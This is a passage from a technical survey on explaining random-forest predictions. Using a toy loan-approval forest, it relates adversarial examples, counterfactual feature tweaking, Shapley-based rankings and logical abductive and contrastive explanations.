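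*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019), a survey that Ma and colleagues cite, is less clear. It describes a framework that recommends changes to move an example from one class to another, and calls it "a crosswise technique among post-hoc explainability", where "post-hoc" means after training. This description comes right after a discussion of methods that simplify a whole ensemble or rank its features. That placement may have encouraged the global reading, but this is a guess, and none of these works calls feature tweaking global.

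### The case for calling it global

The best argument for the claim is that the candidate values come from the forest and not from the applicant. When a path tests a feature, the published formula moves that feature to just past the threshold, whatever its original value. Anyone who has the loan forest can therefore write down every possible change before meeting an applicant:

- Tree 1: set income to 51.
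- Tree 2: set debt to 19.
- Tree 3: set income to 41 and debt to 29.

These templates are the same for everyone and can lie anywhere in the forest, however far from the applicant's record. Ma and colleagues define a local explanation as one that focuses on a small region around a sample. LIME, a widely used local method, does this by fitting a simple model to points sampled near the record, but feature tweaking uses no such region.

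Tolomei and colleagues also sort each list of recommendations by feature importance, which they calculate once for the whole forest. Two advertisers with different ads therefore see their recommendations in the same order of priority.

Every input to a forest falls into one of the same finite set of boxes. Haddouchi and Berrado (2024), in *A survey and taxonomy of methods interpreting random forest models*, describe a 2021 method by Blanchart that uses these boxes. It divides the input space into regions where the model's prediction is constant, then finds the closest counterfactual for a given record. For the loan forest, these regions amount to the earlier table of votes, which describes the whole model. The table also shows the nearest region to applicant A where the forest approves the loan, which is a local explanation.

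Feature tweaking never produces such a table, because each of its templates comes from a single tree and doesn't account for the forest's vote. The list above doesn't show that A can get the loan with tree 2's template while B can't get it with any of the three. To determine this, the algorithm has to run each applicant's changed records through the forest.

The parts of the forest it uses also depend on the applicant, because it skips trees that already approve. For A and C, it never uses the paths in tree 3. The version in *Explaining Predictions from Tree-based Boosting Ensembles* (2019) depends even more on the record, because features that already meet a path's condition keep their values.

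The claim may also come from the Yahoo experiment. Tolomei and colleagues ran the algorithm on 100 low-quality ads and found which features the recommendations mentioned most often. They drew a conclusion about low-quality pages in general from the most common feature, which concerns the ratio of text to links. They also measured how often the raters found the advice on each feature helpful, and noted that the features with the most helpful advice were among the most predictive in the forest.

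Those charts pool explanations from separate runs of the algorithm, one for each ad, though someone who mainly remembers the charts could easily conclude that the method explains the whole model. The pool contains only low-quality ads that the forest had classified correctly, so the charts give no direct evidence about what would make the forest downgrade a good ad.

### Three meanings of "global"

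Much of the confusion comes from using the same word for a search that uses the structure of the whole model, a summary that pools many local results, and an explanation that holds for every input.

A method can use the whole forest and still explain only one prediction. Any exact search for the nearest adversarial example, such as the Kantchelian programme, has to take account of every tree. Ma and colleagues' minimal cores also come from a formula that contains the entire forest, but they rightly call a core a local explanation, because the core of A's refusal explains only A's refusal. Feature tweaking ignores the paths of some trees, so it has less claim to be called global on these grounds.

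Ma and colleagues use "global" to mean pooled from local results. Their M-Shapley values score each feature by combining the cores of many records. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) express the same idea in the subtitle of *Explainable AI for Trees*, "From Local Explanations to Global Understanding". Blanco, Japón and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal probabilistic feature shifts for reclassification in tree ensembles*, use one method to explain both single predictions and the whole ensemble. They use it to look for the few features a person should concentrate on to have the best chance of reaching the desired class, and to rank the most important features in the ensemble.

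Haddouchi and Berrado reviewed 59 methods for interpreting random forests and found that 55 per cent had more than one objective. For example, a set of rules can describe the forest's general behaviour and also explain one prediction by showing which rule applied. Feature tweaking, which the review did not include, can also contribute to a global summary, but only if someone runs it on many records.

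OptExplain, the method of Zhang, Hóu and colleagues, comes closer to an explanation that holds for every input, and it doesn't require choosing a single case to explain. It treats each path in the forest as a rule and removes comparisons and rules that carry little information. It then groups the remaining rules by how strongly they favour each class and keeps a limited number from each group, starting with those that cover the most training records. An optimiser adjusts the settings to find a short rule set that still gives the same predictions as the forest on most of the test data. For a forest trained on diabetes data, the rules contained 65,247 conditions before simplification.

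The resulting rules don't mention an individual either. *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024) gives an example from census data, where the model predicts whether someone earns more than 50,000 dollars. The rule predicts that they do if they work at most 89.5 hours a week, are older than 27.5 and at most 60.5, and have a capital gain above 7,055.5. The paper defines a global explanation as a set of rules that approximates the model's overall behaviour, so an explanation that covers every input can still be wrong about some of them.

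Some explanations apply to more than one person but not to everyone. *Local and Regional Counterfactual Rules* (2022) gives rules that are likely to change the decision for an individual or a whole subgroup. In the loan forest, one such rule would be that any refused applicant with a debt of at most 30 can get the loan by raising their income above 50. This rule works for A and C but not for B. A minimal core also applies to anyone who shares the values it lists.

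### Adversarial pairs around one record

Adversarial examples can also serve as raw material for an explanation that is local by design. Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *ABLE*, use them to fit a simple model around one prediction. The method works as follows:

1. Add small random changes to the record to create 150 neighbours.
2. Attack each neighbour until the model's prediction flips.
3. Attack the flipped point until the prediction flips back.
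4. Fit a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to all the points from steps 2 and 3, and read its coefficients as the importance of each feature near the record.

Each neighbour yields a pair of points that lie close together on opposite sides of the model's decision boundary. LIME instead samples mostly around the record. If the boundary is far away, nearly all of LIME's points may fall on the same side and provide little information about where the prediction changes.

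Khadka and colleagues tested four versions of ABLE on three kinds of neural network and six tabular data sets. They measured how well the simple model's probabilities matched the network's on nearby points, using $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect match. The best version averaged 0.906, compared with 0.502 for LIME and 0.612 for the best rival. These scores probably overstate ABLE's advantage, because each method was tested on points from its own neighbourhood. ABLE's was deliberately small, and a linear model fits more easily over a short distance. ABLE's explanations were also fairly stable when the record changed slightly, but the best version scored only a little higher than the best rival, at 0.932 against 0.903.

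None of these tests used a forest, and Khadka and colleagues leave other types of model to future work. Three of the four versions use attacks that follow a gradient, so they would fail on a forest, as other gradient attacks do. The fourth uses HopSkipJump, which needs only the model's predictions, so it could in principle run on a forest. It had the lowest average $R^2$ of the four, 0.831, but still did better than all the rivals.

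In the loan forest, suppose the attack always finds the nearest flip and all of A's neighbours are within 0.5 of A's record. Each neighbour is then closer to the debt threshold of 20 than to the income threshold of 50, so the two points in every pair lie on opposite sides of the debt threshold. The logistic regression would give debt nearly all the weight and income almost none, although a higher income would also get A the loan. For C, who is only 1 short of the income threshold, the weights would be reversed. ABLE's explanation of a forest could therefore depend on the record even more than a minimal core does, since the core of A's refusal includes both features.

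Khadka and colleagues' accuracy measure would also need to change. $R^2$ divides by the variation in the model's output over the test points. The loan forest gives the same output throughout A's box, so the variation is zero and the score is undefined. Real forests have many more thresholds, but their output could still be constant across a small neighbourhood.

### What changes with the record

The following table compares the methods by their inputs and outputs, and by what would be different for another record.

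| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What changes with the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature tweaking | forest and one record | a changed record | the trees searched, the candidates that succeed and the cheapest one |
| Kantchelian programme, OCEAN | forest and one record | the nearest changed record | the distances, and so the answer |
| Opt-attack | the model's predicted classes and one record | a nearby changed record | the directions searched and the answer |
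| Minimal core | forest and one record | features whose values guarantee the prediction | the features in the core |
| MUC-attack | forest and one record | a nearby changed record | the ranges searched and the answer |
| ABLE | a model (so far only neural networks) and one record | a weight for each feature | the adversarial pairs and the weights |
| M-Shapley | the cores of many records | a score for each feature | nothing for a single record, but the scores depend on the pool |
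| Veritas without a starting record | forest and a condition to meet | one record that meets it | nothing, as there is no starting record |
| OptExplain | forest and a data set | a short set of rules | nothing, though different rules apply to different records |

Ma and colleagues' claim is therefore wrong as stated, especially the word "only", because feature tweaking computes nothing but explanations of single predictions. It does, however, take its candidate changes from thresholds throughout the forest, and Tolomei and colleagues pooled its results to draw general conclusions. Adversarial methods for forests often search the whole model to explain a single decision.

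The difference matters to the people who receive these explanations. If applicant A is told to cut debt to 19, A might reasonably infer that the lender approves anyone who owes less than 20, and that inference would mislead B.

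## What do many adversarial examples reveal about the forest as a whole?

Thousands of adversarial examples from the same forest tend to change the same few features, even though advice based on one example may fail for the next applicant. Counting how often each feature changes is one way to describe the whole model using results from single predictions. Other researchers combine minimal cores, gradients or Shapley values, which divide credit among features using a method from game theory.

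### The same few features

Cascioli and colleagues used the Kantchelian programme to generate 10,000 adversarial examples for each of two data sets, MNIST (784 pixels) and webspam (254 features), and counted how often each feature changed. In both data sets, fewer than a tenth of the features changed in more than 5 per cent of the examples. On MNIST, that is at most 78 pixels.

They hypothesize that some parts of a tree ensemble are unusually sensitive. Crossing a threshold there changes the output a lot, so attacks on very different records often cross the same thresholds. On MNIST, a simpler cause probably contributes too. The corner pixels are black in nearly every image, so testing them is of little use, and changing a pixel that no tree tests has no effect on the output. The counts alone don't show whether the ensemble ignores a rarely changed feature or uses it but can be attacked without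 changing it.

### Attacking with most features fixed

If attacks mostly change the same features, a search can save time by holding the others at their original values. This makes some branches of the trees unreachable, so Cascioli and colleagues remove them before the search starts.

Suppose the search may change only debt. Applicant A's income stays at 45, so tree 1 always refuses the loan, and the income comparison in tree 3 always has the same result. The search can therefore drop two of the forest's four comparisons. It still finds that a debt of 20 gets A the loan, and this answer also holds in the full forest, because A can't reach the removed branches without a change in income.

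The pruned search finds nothing for applicant B, whose income alone guarantees refusal, even though B could get the loan by changing both features. Cascioli and colleagues call this a false negative. Their "mixed" search handles such cases by running the full search whenever the pruned one finds nothing or runs out of time.

They choose the features to keep as follows:

1. Attack 100 records with the full search and rank the features by how often they changed.
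2. Keep the top 5 per cent, attack 100 new records, and count the false negatives.
3. If there are too many, keep 10, then 20, then 30 per cent, with 100 new records for each test.
4. If even 30 per cent is not enough, settle for 40 per cent.

"Too many" has a precise meaning here. Suppose that a pruned search would miss $K$ of the $N$ records in the data. The number of misses $V$ in a random sample of $n$ records then follows the hypergeometric distribution:

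$$P(V = k) = \frac{\binom{K}{k}\binom{N-K}{n-k}}{\binom{N}{n}}.$$

Cascioli and colleagues use the observed misses to calculate an upper confidence limit on the true miss rate, and they accept the features only if this limit is below 25 per cent. They want 90 per cent confidence overall and may run four tests, so they allow each test a quarter of the 10 per cent chance of error. With 100 records, a set of features passes if the pruned search misses about 16 or fewer.

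The experiments tested the method on ten data sets with random forests, boosted trees from the XGBoost library, and GROOT forests, which are trained to be harder to attack. They included attacks on 10,000 test records for each model. The table gives the results for Veritas on the random forests and XGBoost models.

| Data set | Features | Random forest: kept | Random forest: missed | XGBoost: kept | XGBoost: missed |
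|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covertype | 54 | 5.9% | 4.4% | 5.9% | 11.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 784 | 10.7% | 7.4% | 9.3% | 3.7% |
| Higgs | 33 | 31.3% | 6.8% | 20.0% | 2.9% |
| MiniBooNE | 51 | 19.2% | 4.8% | 14.8% | 3.8% |
| MNIST | 784 | 10.5% | 3.5% | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Prostate | 103 | 13.1% | 10.0% | 11.2% | 6.1% |
| Road safety | 33 | 18.8% | 11.1% | 31.9% | 9.7% |
| Sensorless | 48 | 21.2% | 11.2% | 17.5% | 14.7% |
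| Vehicle | 101 | 23.0% | 17.1% | 18.6% | 13.6% |
| Webspam | 254 | 10.6% | 2.8% | 5.3% | 10.2% |

On average, across all the models and both attacks, the search kept 17 per cent of the features and missed 7.5 per cent of the adversarial examples. At worst, it missed 17.1 per cent. In their preprint, which did not include GROOT forests, Cascioli and colleagues had reported keeping 19.1 per cent of the features and missing 6.4 per cent of the adversarial examples on average and 11.8 per cent at worst.

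The misses exclude searches that ran out of time. On the vehicle data, the pruned Veritas search found an adversarial example for only 67.3 per cent of the records that had one in the random forest, partly because it often hit its time limit of a tenth of a second.

The pruned and mixed searches gave larger speedups on random forests than on boosted trees. The pruned search was 9.4 times as fast as the full search on random forests and 4.7 times as fast on boosted trees, while the mixed search was 3.5 and 2.7 times as fast. The mixed search finds an adversarial example whenever the full search can, but not always the nearest one.

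Cascioli and colleagues saw no consistent gain in speed on data sets with fewer than 25 features, and they tested only attacks that limit the largest change to any single feature. Ma and colleagues tested their explanations on six data sets, four of which have fewer than 25 features. For forests trained on so few features, there is little evidence on whether attacks concentrate on a small share of them.

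### Why the list says something about the forest

Cascioli and colleagues draw their list of features from attacks that each start from one record, then test it on records that played no part in choosing it. If the list passes, changing these features is enough to flip most of the predictions that an attacker could flip at all. A list that passes therefore describes how the ensemble behaves over a whole population, rather than only summarising the attacks used to build it. The Yahoo charts, which counted the features in feature tweaking's recommendations, were not tested this way.

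*Explainable AI needs formalization* defines a global attribution more strictly, as a property of the model only. The list doesn't quite meet this definition, because a different set of records, maximum change or attack could produce another list. For example, the Kantchelian programme generally needed slightly more features than Veritas.

The test can also tolerate mistakes that all affect the same kind of person. Suppose that 90 of 100 applicants resemble A, 10 resemble B, and an attack may change each feature by up to 16. Changing debt alone gets the loan for everyone like A, but applicants like B cannot get it without a higher income. The test allows ten misses in 100, so the method would select debt and leave out income.

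The list shows which features can easily change the forest's predictions, which is useful for deciding which entries on a loan application to verify. It doesn't include thresholds or directions, so an applicant would still need a search that starts from their own record.

### Shapley values

A Shapley value divides a payout among players who produced it together. In machine learning, the players are the features and the payout is usually the model's prediction. Add the features one at a time, note how much the payout changes when feature $i$ joins, and average that change over every possible order:

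$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big(\Omega(S \cup \{i\}) - \Omega(S)\big).$$

Here $F$ is the set of all features and $\Omega(S)$ is the payout, or "worth", of the features in $S$. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in $S$ come before $i$.

For the loan forest, we start from an approved applicant with an income of 60 and a debt of 10, and count approval as 1 and refusal as 0. We then replace this applicant's values with those of A or B, one at a time.

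| Applicant | Income first, then debt | Debt first, then income | Income's value | Debt's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (45, 24) | 0, then −1 | 0, then −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| B (30, 35) | −1, then 0 | −1, then 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The forest predicts refusal for A only when both values have changed, but for B when either one has. Their Shapley values are identical because averaging over the orders in which the features change removes this difference. A reader therefore can't tell from the Shapley values that B has to correct both features and A only one.

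A model normally needs a value for every feature, so leaving features out requires a rule. The classical approach is to retrain the model on only the features in $S$. SHAP, a popular method for explaining single predictions, typically replaces the missing features with values drawn from the whole data set. *VARSHAP* (2025) objects that this makes a supposedly local explanation depend on the population. The explanation may reflect a feature's average effect and mislead someone studying a subgroup, such as patients whom a risk factor affects differently from everyone else.

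The formula covers every subset of the features, and the number of subsets doubles with each added feature. Lundberg and colleagues introduced the first algorithm to compute such explanations for trees in polynomial time. This makes it practical to explain every record in a data set and combine the results.

### Scoring features by their cores

Ma and colleagues replace the prediction with a count of minimal cores, the sets of feature values that guarantee a prediction. In M-Shapley, the worth of a set $S$ for a class $c$ is

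$$\Omega(S) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \iota_j, \qquad \iota_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S \subseteq M_j \text{ and } y_j = c \\ -1 & \text{if } S \subseteq M_j \text{ and } y_j \neq c \\ 0 & \text{if } S \not\subseteq M_j, \end{cases}$$

where $M_j$ is the core of record $j$ and $y_j$ is its class. Ma and colleagues then put this worth into the Shapley formula. They present the result as a global explanation that can be specific to one class, which they say SHAP's scores are not.

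If the pool contains only A and B, both records count as +1 for the class "refused". A's core is income and debt together, while B's core is either income alone or debt alone, depending on which the solver returns.

| | B's core is income | B's core is debt |
|---|---|---|
| Worth of the empty set | 2 | 2 |
| Worth of income | 2 | 1 |
| Worth of debt | 1 | 2 |
| Worth of income and debt | 1 | 1 |
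| **Score for income** | 0 | −1 |
| **Score for debt** | −1 | 0 |

The empty set has a worth of 2 because every core contains it. If B's core is income, the two scores are

$$\phi_{\text{income}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(2-2) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-1) = 0, \qquad \phi_{\text{debt}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-2) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-2) = -1.$$

Income ranks above debt. If the solver returns debt instead, the ranking reverses, even though the forest and the applicants are the same. A larger pool doesn't necessarily fix this, because a solver that always tries to drop debt first will return income for every applicant like B, and the error grows with the number of such applicants. Averaging over all of a record's cores would give both features −0.5 here, but a record in a large forest may have very many cores.

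For any number of features $d$, the M-Shapley formula simplifies to

$$\phi_i = \sum_{\substack{j:\; y_j \neq c \\ i \notin M_j}} \frac{1}{d - |M_j|} \;-\; \sum_{\substack{j:\; y_j = c \\ i \notin M_j}} \frac{1}{d - |M_j|}.$$

Each record in class $c$ subtracts one point, split equally among the features outside its core, and each record in another class adds one point, split the same way. A record whose core contains every feature, like A's, has no effect. Ma and colleagues checked every subset of features for their heart disease and breast cancer forests and proposed random sampling for larger problems. With the simplified formula, neither is necessary. Once the cores are known, computing exact scores takes almost no time, even for the 784 pixels of MNIST.

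The simplified formula also makes it easier to see what the scores measure. Suppose another lender's forest uses income, debt, savings and postcode. The core for one refused applicant is income and debt, and the core for one approved applicant is income and savings. For the class "refused", debt scores +0.5 and savings −0.5. Income and postcode both score 0, although income is in both cores and postcode is in neither. M-Shapley therefore shows which class a feature helps to guarantee more often, but a score near zero doesn't distinguish a feature the forest always needs from one it never needs.

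To test their ranking, Ma and colleagues replaced the values of the highest-ranked features with each feature's mean, retrained the forest and measured its accuracy. They averaged the results over 30 random shuffles of the data. Accuracy kept falling as they replaced more features, and they concluded that M-Shapley measures importance effectively.

But accuracy would usually fall in any order, since each replacement removes information. A fair test would compare the ranking with a random one, or with Breiman's importance scores, to see which makes accuracy fall fastest. Ma and colleagues describe no such comparison. A retrained forest can also make up for a lost feature with another that carries similar information, so the test shows more about what the data contain than about what the original forest relied on.

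A ranking can explain a model well and still be a poor guide to which features to remove before retraining. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen, which show that the axioms behind Shapley values don't guarantee a good choice of features. The quantity that Shapley values divide among the features has to suit the purpose. SAGE, another Shapley method, comes closer when the purpose is to find which features a model's performance depends on, because it divides a quantity based on the model's prediction error over the data set.

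### Average relevance in malware detectors

Melis, Maiorca and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Black-box Android Malware Detection*, average local explanations more directly. They worked with 121,329 harmless and 5,615 malicious Android apps. Each feature records whether an app contains a certain item, such as a request for permission to send text messages. For one app $x$ and a model with the output $f$, they multiply the gradient by the app's features and rescale the result:

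$$v = \nabla f(x) \cdot x, \qquad r = \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert_1}.$$

The multiplication is feature by feature, so a feature that the app doesn't contain gets zero relevance. The absolute values in $r$ add up to 1. Melis and colleagues then average $r$ separately over all harmless apps, all malware, and each of the 15 largest malware families.

A random forest has no useful gradient, so a support vector machine trained to imitate the forest's labels served as a smooth substitute. It agreed with the forest on more than 99 per cent of the test apps. High agreement is easy to reach here because only 4.4 per cent of the apps are malware. A substitute that called every app harmless would probably agree with an accurate forest about 96 per cent of the time. Two models can also agree on nearly every label and still have different gradients.

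Permissions and suspicious calls to the phone's software had high average relevance. Malware families differed in how they communicated, for example by text message or over the web, and in what information they took. All three detectors concentrated relevance on very few features. Melis and colleagues considered this a weakness because malware authors might escape detection by changing only a few of them. Cascioli and colleagues later found a similar concentration by running attacks. This is stronger evidence because a high average relevance doesn't prove that changing the feature flips any prediction.

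The forest and the two support vector machine detectors also had very similar patterns of relevance. Melis and colleagues inferred that an attack on one detector would often work on the others. Some of the forest's similarity may come from the method, because the forest's explanation comes from a support vector machine of the same type as one of the other detectors.

### What averaging hides

Melis and colleagues warn that averaging can understate features that matter greatly for only a few apps, as one of their examples shows. Their linear detector recognised an app from the SmsWatcher family, which the forest missed, largely by three components with 9.72 per cent of the relevance each. These components occur in 0.04 per cent of the malware, or about two apps. Even if they were equally relevant in both, each would average about 0.004 per cent over all malware. SmsWatcher is not among the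 15 largest families, so no family average would show them either.

The order of the steps also affects the ranking. Melis and colleagues average the positive and negative values first, then rank the features by the size of the result. If a feature points towards malware in half the apps and away from it in the other half, its values can cancel out completely. Many SHAP users take absolute values before averaging, which prevents the cancellation but discards the direction of the feature's effect.

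Either order can hide rare effects. Lundberg and colleagues, who build global summaries from the local Shapley values of boosted trees, point out that a feature with low global importance can matter a great deal for some individuals. Suppose one feature shifts the prediction by 0.5 for one person in a hundred and has no effect on the rest, so its average absolute effect is 0.005. A feature that shifts everyone's prediction by 0.01, up for half and down for the rest, would score twice as high.

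*InstaSHAP* (2025) recommends using the variance of a feature's Shapley values over all inputs, since a feature with a value of zero on one input may still matter on others. Variance gives large effects more weight, so the rare feature would now score about 25 times as high as the common one. But readers still can't tell from a single number which people the feature affects. That requires plotting a point for each record or averaging over smaller groups, which someone has to choose. Melis and colleagues averaged over malware families.

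A model can depend on a feature even when the feature's average absolute SHAP value is small, so a small average does not by itself justify dropping the feature (Bhattacharjee, 2025). Computing SHAP values involves testing the model on combinations of values that never occur in the data, and someone could design a model whose behaviour on those combinations masks its use of the feature. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* proposes shuffling each column of the data separately before computing the values. The average then covers those combinations as well, and a small result does justify dropping the feature. For a forest, however, many of the shuffled records would fall in sparse regions where its answers are arbitrary, so a feature could also score highly for effects that no real applicant would experience.

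## How are global explanations and adversarial examples logically related?

Rankings and averages do not show which people a feature affects. Logic makes it possible to derive a global explanation from adversarial examples without losing any information. Given a complete description of the cases in which the forest approves an applicant, one can derive every rule by which it refuses one. For a single applicant, the features that explain a decision are similarly related to the features that could change it.

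### Why refusal, and why not approval?

Minimal cores, or abductive explanations, answer the question "why?". Contrastive explanations answer "why not?": each is a minimal set of features that, if free to change, can alter the prediction. For a record $v$ and a forest $\kappa$ that predicts class $c$, fixing the features in a set $X$ guarantees the prediction if

$$\forall x:\; \Big[\bigwedge_{i \in X} x_i = v_i\Big] \rightarrow \kappa(x) = c,$$

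and freeing the features in a set $Y$ can change it if

$$\exists x:\; \Big[\bigwedge_{i \notin Y} x_i = v_i\Big] \wedge \kappa(x) \neq c.$$

In the loan forest, A and B have opposite explanations.

| Applicant | Abductive explanations | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| A (45, 24) | income and debt together | income alone; debt alone |
| B (30, 35) | income alone; debt alone | income and debt together |

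Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, proved that the abductive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, and vice versa, so either collection determines the other. A hitting set contains at least one member of every set in a collection, and it is minimal if removing any member stops it from being a hitting set. A has two contrastive explanations with one feature each, so its only abductive explanation contains both features. B has a single contrastive explanation containing both features, so each feature alone is an abductive explanation.

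The relationship is less obvious with a third feature. Suppose another lender's applicant could get the loan by changing income alone or by changing both debt and savings. Every abductive explanation must then contain income and either debt or savings, so there are two such explanations.

Suppose we fix some features but none from a particular contrastive explanation. Every feature in that explanation can still change, so the prediction can flip despite the fixed values. If we instead fix at least one feature from every contrastive explanation, the free features don't contain a complete one, so the prediction can't flip. Ignatiev and colleagues took this result from Reiter's work in the 1980s on finding the faulty parts of a system.

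A feature therefore belongs to some abductive explanation exactly when it belongs to some contrastive one, as Marques-Silva (2022) points out in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*. This helps with B's earlier problem. A solver that returns only one core may include income and leave out debt, but B's only contrastive explanation includes both. For A it is the other way round, since a single contrastive explanation may include only debt. Someone who can see only one explanation of each kind would benefit from asking for both kinds.

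Ignatiev and colleagues also found a strong correlation between contrastive explanations and SHAP's explanations. The two can still differ, as in the loan forest, where A and B had identical Shapley values but opposite contrastive explanations.

The features that an adversarial example changes always include a contrastive explanation, but they may also include unnecessary features. For example, the point with an income of 43.2 and a debt of 20, which MUC-attack could find for A, changes both features when changing debt alone would be enough. Every abductive explanation must contain at least one of the changed features, so an adversarial example that changes very few features narrows the search for explanations a lot. *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (2021) uses batches of such examples to speed up the search for explanations of language models.

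With more than two classes, a user can ask why the model didn't choose a particular alternative. In *Why this and not that?*, Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025) study questions of the form "Why P but not Q?" by computing and comparing causes for P and Q. They implemented this for logical formulas, not forests.

### From approving regions to refusal rules

A year before the result about single records, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva proved a global version that doesn't start from any record (*On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, 2019). They call a minimal set of feature values that guarantees a prediction an "absolute explanation", and a minimal set that guarantees a different prediction a "counterexample". A counterexample therefore describes a region of inputs, unlike an adversarial example, which is a single input.

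For refusal in the loan forest, the counterexamples are the two approving regions. The absolute explanations are three rules, and anyone who meets one of them gets a refusal:

- income is at most 40
- debt is above 30
- income is at most 50 and debt is above 20.

Two sets of conditions "break" each other if they require incompatible values of the same feature. The theorem is that every explanation breaks every counterexample. The table shows which feature causes the conflict.

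| Refusal rule | Against "income above 50, debt at most 30" | Against "income above 40, debt at most 20" |
|---|---|---|
| Income at most 40 | income | income |
| Debt above 30 | debt | debt |
| Income at most 50, debt above 20 | income | debt |

A refusal rule and an approving region must conflict. Otherwise, some applicant could fit both, and the forest would have to both refuse and approve the same person, which is impossible because a forest gives only one answer per input.

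One can also work backwards from the approving regions to the refusal rules. A rule must break the first region by requiring an income of at most 50 or a debt above 30. It must break the second by requiring an income of at most 40 or a debt above 20. Two options for each region give four combinations.

| To break the first region | To break the second region | Result |
|---|---|---|
| income at most 50 | income at most 40 | income at most 40 |
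| income at most 50 | debt above 20 | income at most 50 and debt above 20 |
| debt above 30 | income at most 40 | unnecessary, since either condition is enough |
| debt above 30 | debt above 20 | debt above 30 |

This recovers all three rules, because the two regions together contain everyone the forest approves. Anyone who fits a rule that conflicts with both regions lies outside both, so the forest refuses them. Without the second region, the method would produce the rule "refuse if income is at most 50", which is wrong for someone with an income of 45 and a debt of 20. A complete set of counterexamples contains the same information as a complete global explanation, but an incomplete set can lead to false rules.

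Ignatiev and colleagues divide numerical features into intervals and write each condition as "feature equals value". This gives the loan forest three counterexamples instead of two, one for each approving combination of intervals. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) allows sets of values in explanations of single records and shows that a hitting-set duality still holds. A's explanation can then widen from an income of 45 and a debt of 24 to "income at most 50 and debt above 20" without losing the guarantee. B's two explanations widen to "income at most 40" and "debt above 30". Two applicants are therefore enough to recover the loan forest's entire refusal policy, though in a larger forest nobody would know in advance which applicants to choose.

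### What one adversarial example adds

A's nearest adversarial example has an income of 45 and a debt of 20. It shows that an income of 45 doesn't guarantee refusal, but not whether the forest would approve someone with an income of 60 and a debt of 25. Dropping every condition that the approval doesn't need gives a more general result, "income above 40 and debt at most 20", which is one of the two counterexamples.

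The 2019 algorithm repeats this step until the list of explanations is complete:

1. Propose the shortest refusal rule that conflicts with every counterexample found so far.
2. Ask a solver whether the rule guarantees refusal. If it does, save it.
3. If it doesn't, the solver returns an applicant who fits the rule but gets approval. Drop the conditions that this approval doesn't need, and add the rest to the list of counterexamples.
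4. Stop when there are no new rules to propose.

On the loan forest, the search could go as follows.

| Proposed rule | Solver's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone | false: income 45, debt 20 | counterexample: income above 40, debt at most 20 |
| Refuse if income is at most 40 | true | first refusal rule |
| Refuse if debt is above 20 | false: income 60, debt 25 | counterexample: income above 50, debt at most 30 |
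| Refuse if debt is above 30 | true | second refusal rule |
| Refuse if income is at most 50 and debt is above 20 | true | third refusal rule |

Two approved applicants were enough here only because the search generalised each one to a region and then proved that these regions covered every approved applicant. Without these steps, even thousands of adversarial examples would guarantee nothing about the remaining applicants.

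A complete list of counterexamples also gives the nearest adversarial example for any applicant. We measure the distance to each region, then change only the values that keep the applicant out of the nearest one. For A, the second region is 4 away and the first is slightly more than 5 away, so the nearest adversarial example is again the one with a debt of 20.

Finding every explanation and counterexample is hard because a model can have exponentially many of them, and each query to the solver is NP-hard. Ignatiev and colleagues demonstrated the duality on small neural networks that distinguish a handwritten 5 from a 6. To keep the number of explanations manageable, they made every pixel black or white and let only a small patch vary. In one image of a 5, the patch had 20 pixels. Making any one of them black guaranteed the answer "5", and the only counterexample made all 20 white. For a 6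 with a patch of seven pixels, the colours were reversed. Both images show the duality clearly, but because all the other pixels kept their original values, the lists explain the network's behaviour only around those two images. They don't show that a complete global explanation of a full-sized model can be computed.

### Explanations that hold within a distance

A contrastive explanation ignores the size of the change. Income would be a contrastive explanation for A whether it had to rise by 5 or by 5,000. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) adds a limit $\epsilon$ on the distance from the original record. An abductive explanation is then a minimal set of features that, held fixed, guarantees no adversarial example within that distance. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that can be changed to flip the prediction within that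 distance. The hitting-set duality holds for every limit.

The table uses Euclidean distance and adds applicant D, who has an income of 38 and a debt of 25.

| Applicant | Limit | Contrastive explanations | Abductive explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (45, 24) | 3 | none | the empty set |
| A | 4.5 | debt | debt |
| A | 6 | income alone; debt alone | income and debt together |
| D (38, 25) | 5 | none | the empty set |
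| D | 6 | income and debt together | income alone; debt alone |
| D | 13 | income | income |

The empty set means no adversarial example lies within the limit, so the refusal holds without fixing any features. At a limit of 6, D can get the loan only by changing both features. At 13, a higher income is enough by itself, and debt is no longer part of the explanation. The choice of limit therefore affects which features appear in an explanation, and a lender who reports one should state the limit.

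Huang and Marques-Silva write that the number of abductive explanations never falls as the limit grows, but for D it falls from two to one. Their proof supports the weaker claim that a set of features that can flip the prediction within one limit can also do so within any larger one, though the set may no longer be minimal.

Any exact search for adversarial examples can therefore be used to compute explanations. The algorithm frees features one at a time, as when shrinking a solver's core, but checks each step by searching for an adversarial example within the limit. For A with a limit of 4.5, freeing income produces no adversarial example, but freeing debt as well does, so the explanation is debt.

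This takes one search per feature. Zhang and colleagues measured 21.4 seconds for an exact search on their MNIST forest. At that rate, searching once for each of the 784 pixels would take about 4.7 hours, although searches with most pixels fixed should be faster. Huang and Marques-Silva also describe a version that tests groups of features together, which needs fewer searches when the explanation is small.

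The search must find an adversarial example whenever one exists. The Kantchelian programme does so if it runs to completion, but Opt-attack and the leaf-tuple attack can miss examples. If an exact search runs out of time, the algorithm can keep the feature fixed. This preserves the guarantee, but the explanation may include unnecessary features.

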